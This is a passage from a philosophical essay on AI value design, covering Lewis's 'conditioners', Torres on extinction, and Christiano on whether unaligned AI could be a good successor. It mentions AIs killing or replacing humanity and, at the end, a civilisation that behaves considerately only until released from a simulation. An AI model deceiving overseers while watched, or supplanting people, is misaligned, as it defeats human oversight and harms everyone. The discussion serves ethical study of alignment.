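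If that is right, human goals have few other possible sources. There might be objective values that any sufficiently wise agent would discover and act on, and these might favour humans. A reliable bargain might protect human goals, but only if some party with something to offer already held them. Without either, the robot will want people cured only if Ada, or somebody in her position, makes it want that.

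This rejoinder seems correct about causes, but it doesn't restore the creator's authority. Children learn their language from their parents, and would not have learned it otherwise, but that doesn't give the parents the right to decide its grammar. The causal point does mean that anyone who denies the creator's authority but still cares about human goals must be careful when building an agent, because they can't rely on a later step to put those goals back.

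Ada might wonder what entitles her to make the choice. *On the Abolition of Man* (Carlsmith 2024) discusses C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*, in which Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would value. He called these people "conditioners". Lewis did not object to teachers who pass on a morality that they think binds them too, and he compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners believe in no such morality and shape people for their own purposes, as a poultry-keeper shapes chickens. Lewis thought such power is tyranny unless a real moral law binds both rulers and ruled.

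Newsome's wish for a standard that doesn't come from the builder has something in common with this. Carlsmith accepts that people who design the values of powerful AIs look like conditioners, especially if they think morality is only a matter of preference. Giving everyone alive a vote wouldn't solve this, since the present generation would still be deciding for all later ones. But an AI designer can't decline to choose. A child left alone grows up with some sort of human nature, but an AI has no natural default to respect, and Yudkowsky thinks the AIs that are easiest to produce would kill us.

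Carlsmith has written against the view that objective moral facts exist, but he is less confident than most LessWrong users that it is false. He wants people to remain able to notice such facts if they exist. This gives Ada a reason to keep the robot's goals revisable, but not to leave them blank, because a robot without goals wouldn't look for objective morality either.

### Successors with other goals

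The loss described so far is judged by our values, but people can disagree about what those values imply. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks why it would be bad if a superintelligent AI with the wrong values killed everyone. Torres is sceptical that this will happen, but uses the scenario to separate the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing, which people usually judge together.

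On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, if an AI persuaded everybody to have no children, using good arguments and no coercion, humanity might fade away over 120 years without anything bad having happened. On further-loss views, humanity's absence afterwards is also bad, because of all the happiness, knowledge or art that will never exist. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, usually because it would end so much suffering, though almost all of them oppose killing anyone to achieve it.

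Torres favours an equivalence view, with qualifications, and still considers a violent extinction unimaginably terrible. Someone with this view can be untroubled by a distant future that lacks human values without being guilty of value deathism, because they think nobody would be left to suffer the loss. They would give the same answer if the loss were easy to prevent. The view gives no reason to be untroubled by a future in which people survive under machines that don't care about them.

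Further-loss views depend heavily on what replaces us. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under such definitions, an AI could kill every human being without causing human extinction. Two people who agree that humanity must not die out may therefore disagree about whether to preserve our species or replace it.

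Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would be a good successor, one to which we could reasonably hand over the future. Sympathy is a poor guide to the second question, because people may sympathise with an AI for reasons that have little to do with what it would do with the universe. But Christiano thinks some AIs could be good successors even if they didn't share our particular preferences.

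Part of his case rests on reciprocity. Roughly, a civilisation could simulate the evolution of another and release it into the real universe only if the simulated civilisation would have done the same for others. Civilisations with this policy would help one another, and any of them might turn out to be the simulated one. The test depends on how a successor would treat others, not on who made it or whose goals it has. But if small differences in values really are fatal, we could pass the universe to a perfectly considerate civilisation and still think the result almost worthless. The test would also be hard to run, because a civilisation that suspected it was in a simulation would have every reason to behave considerately until it was released.
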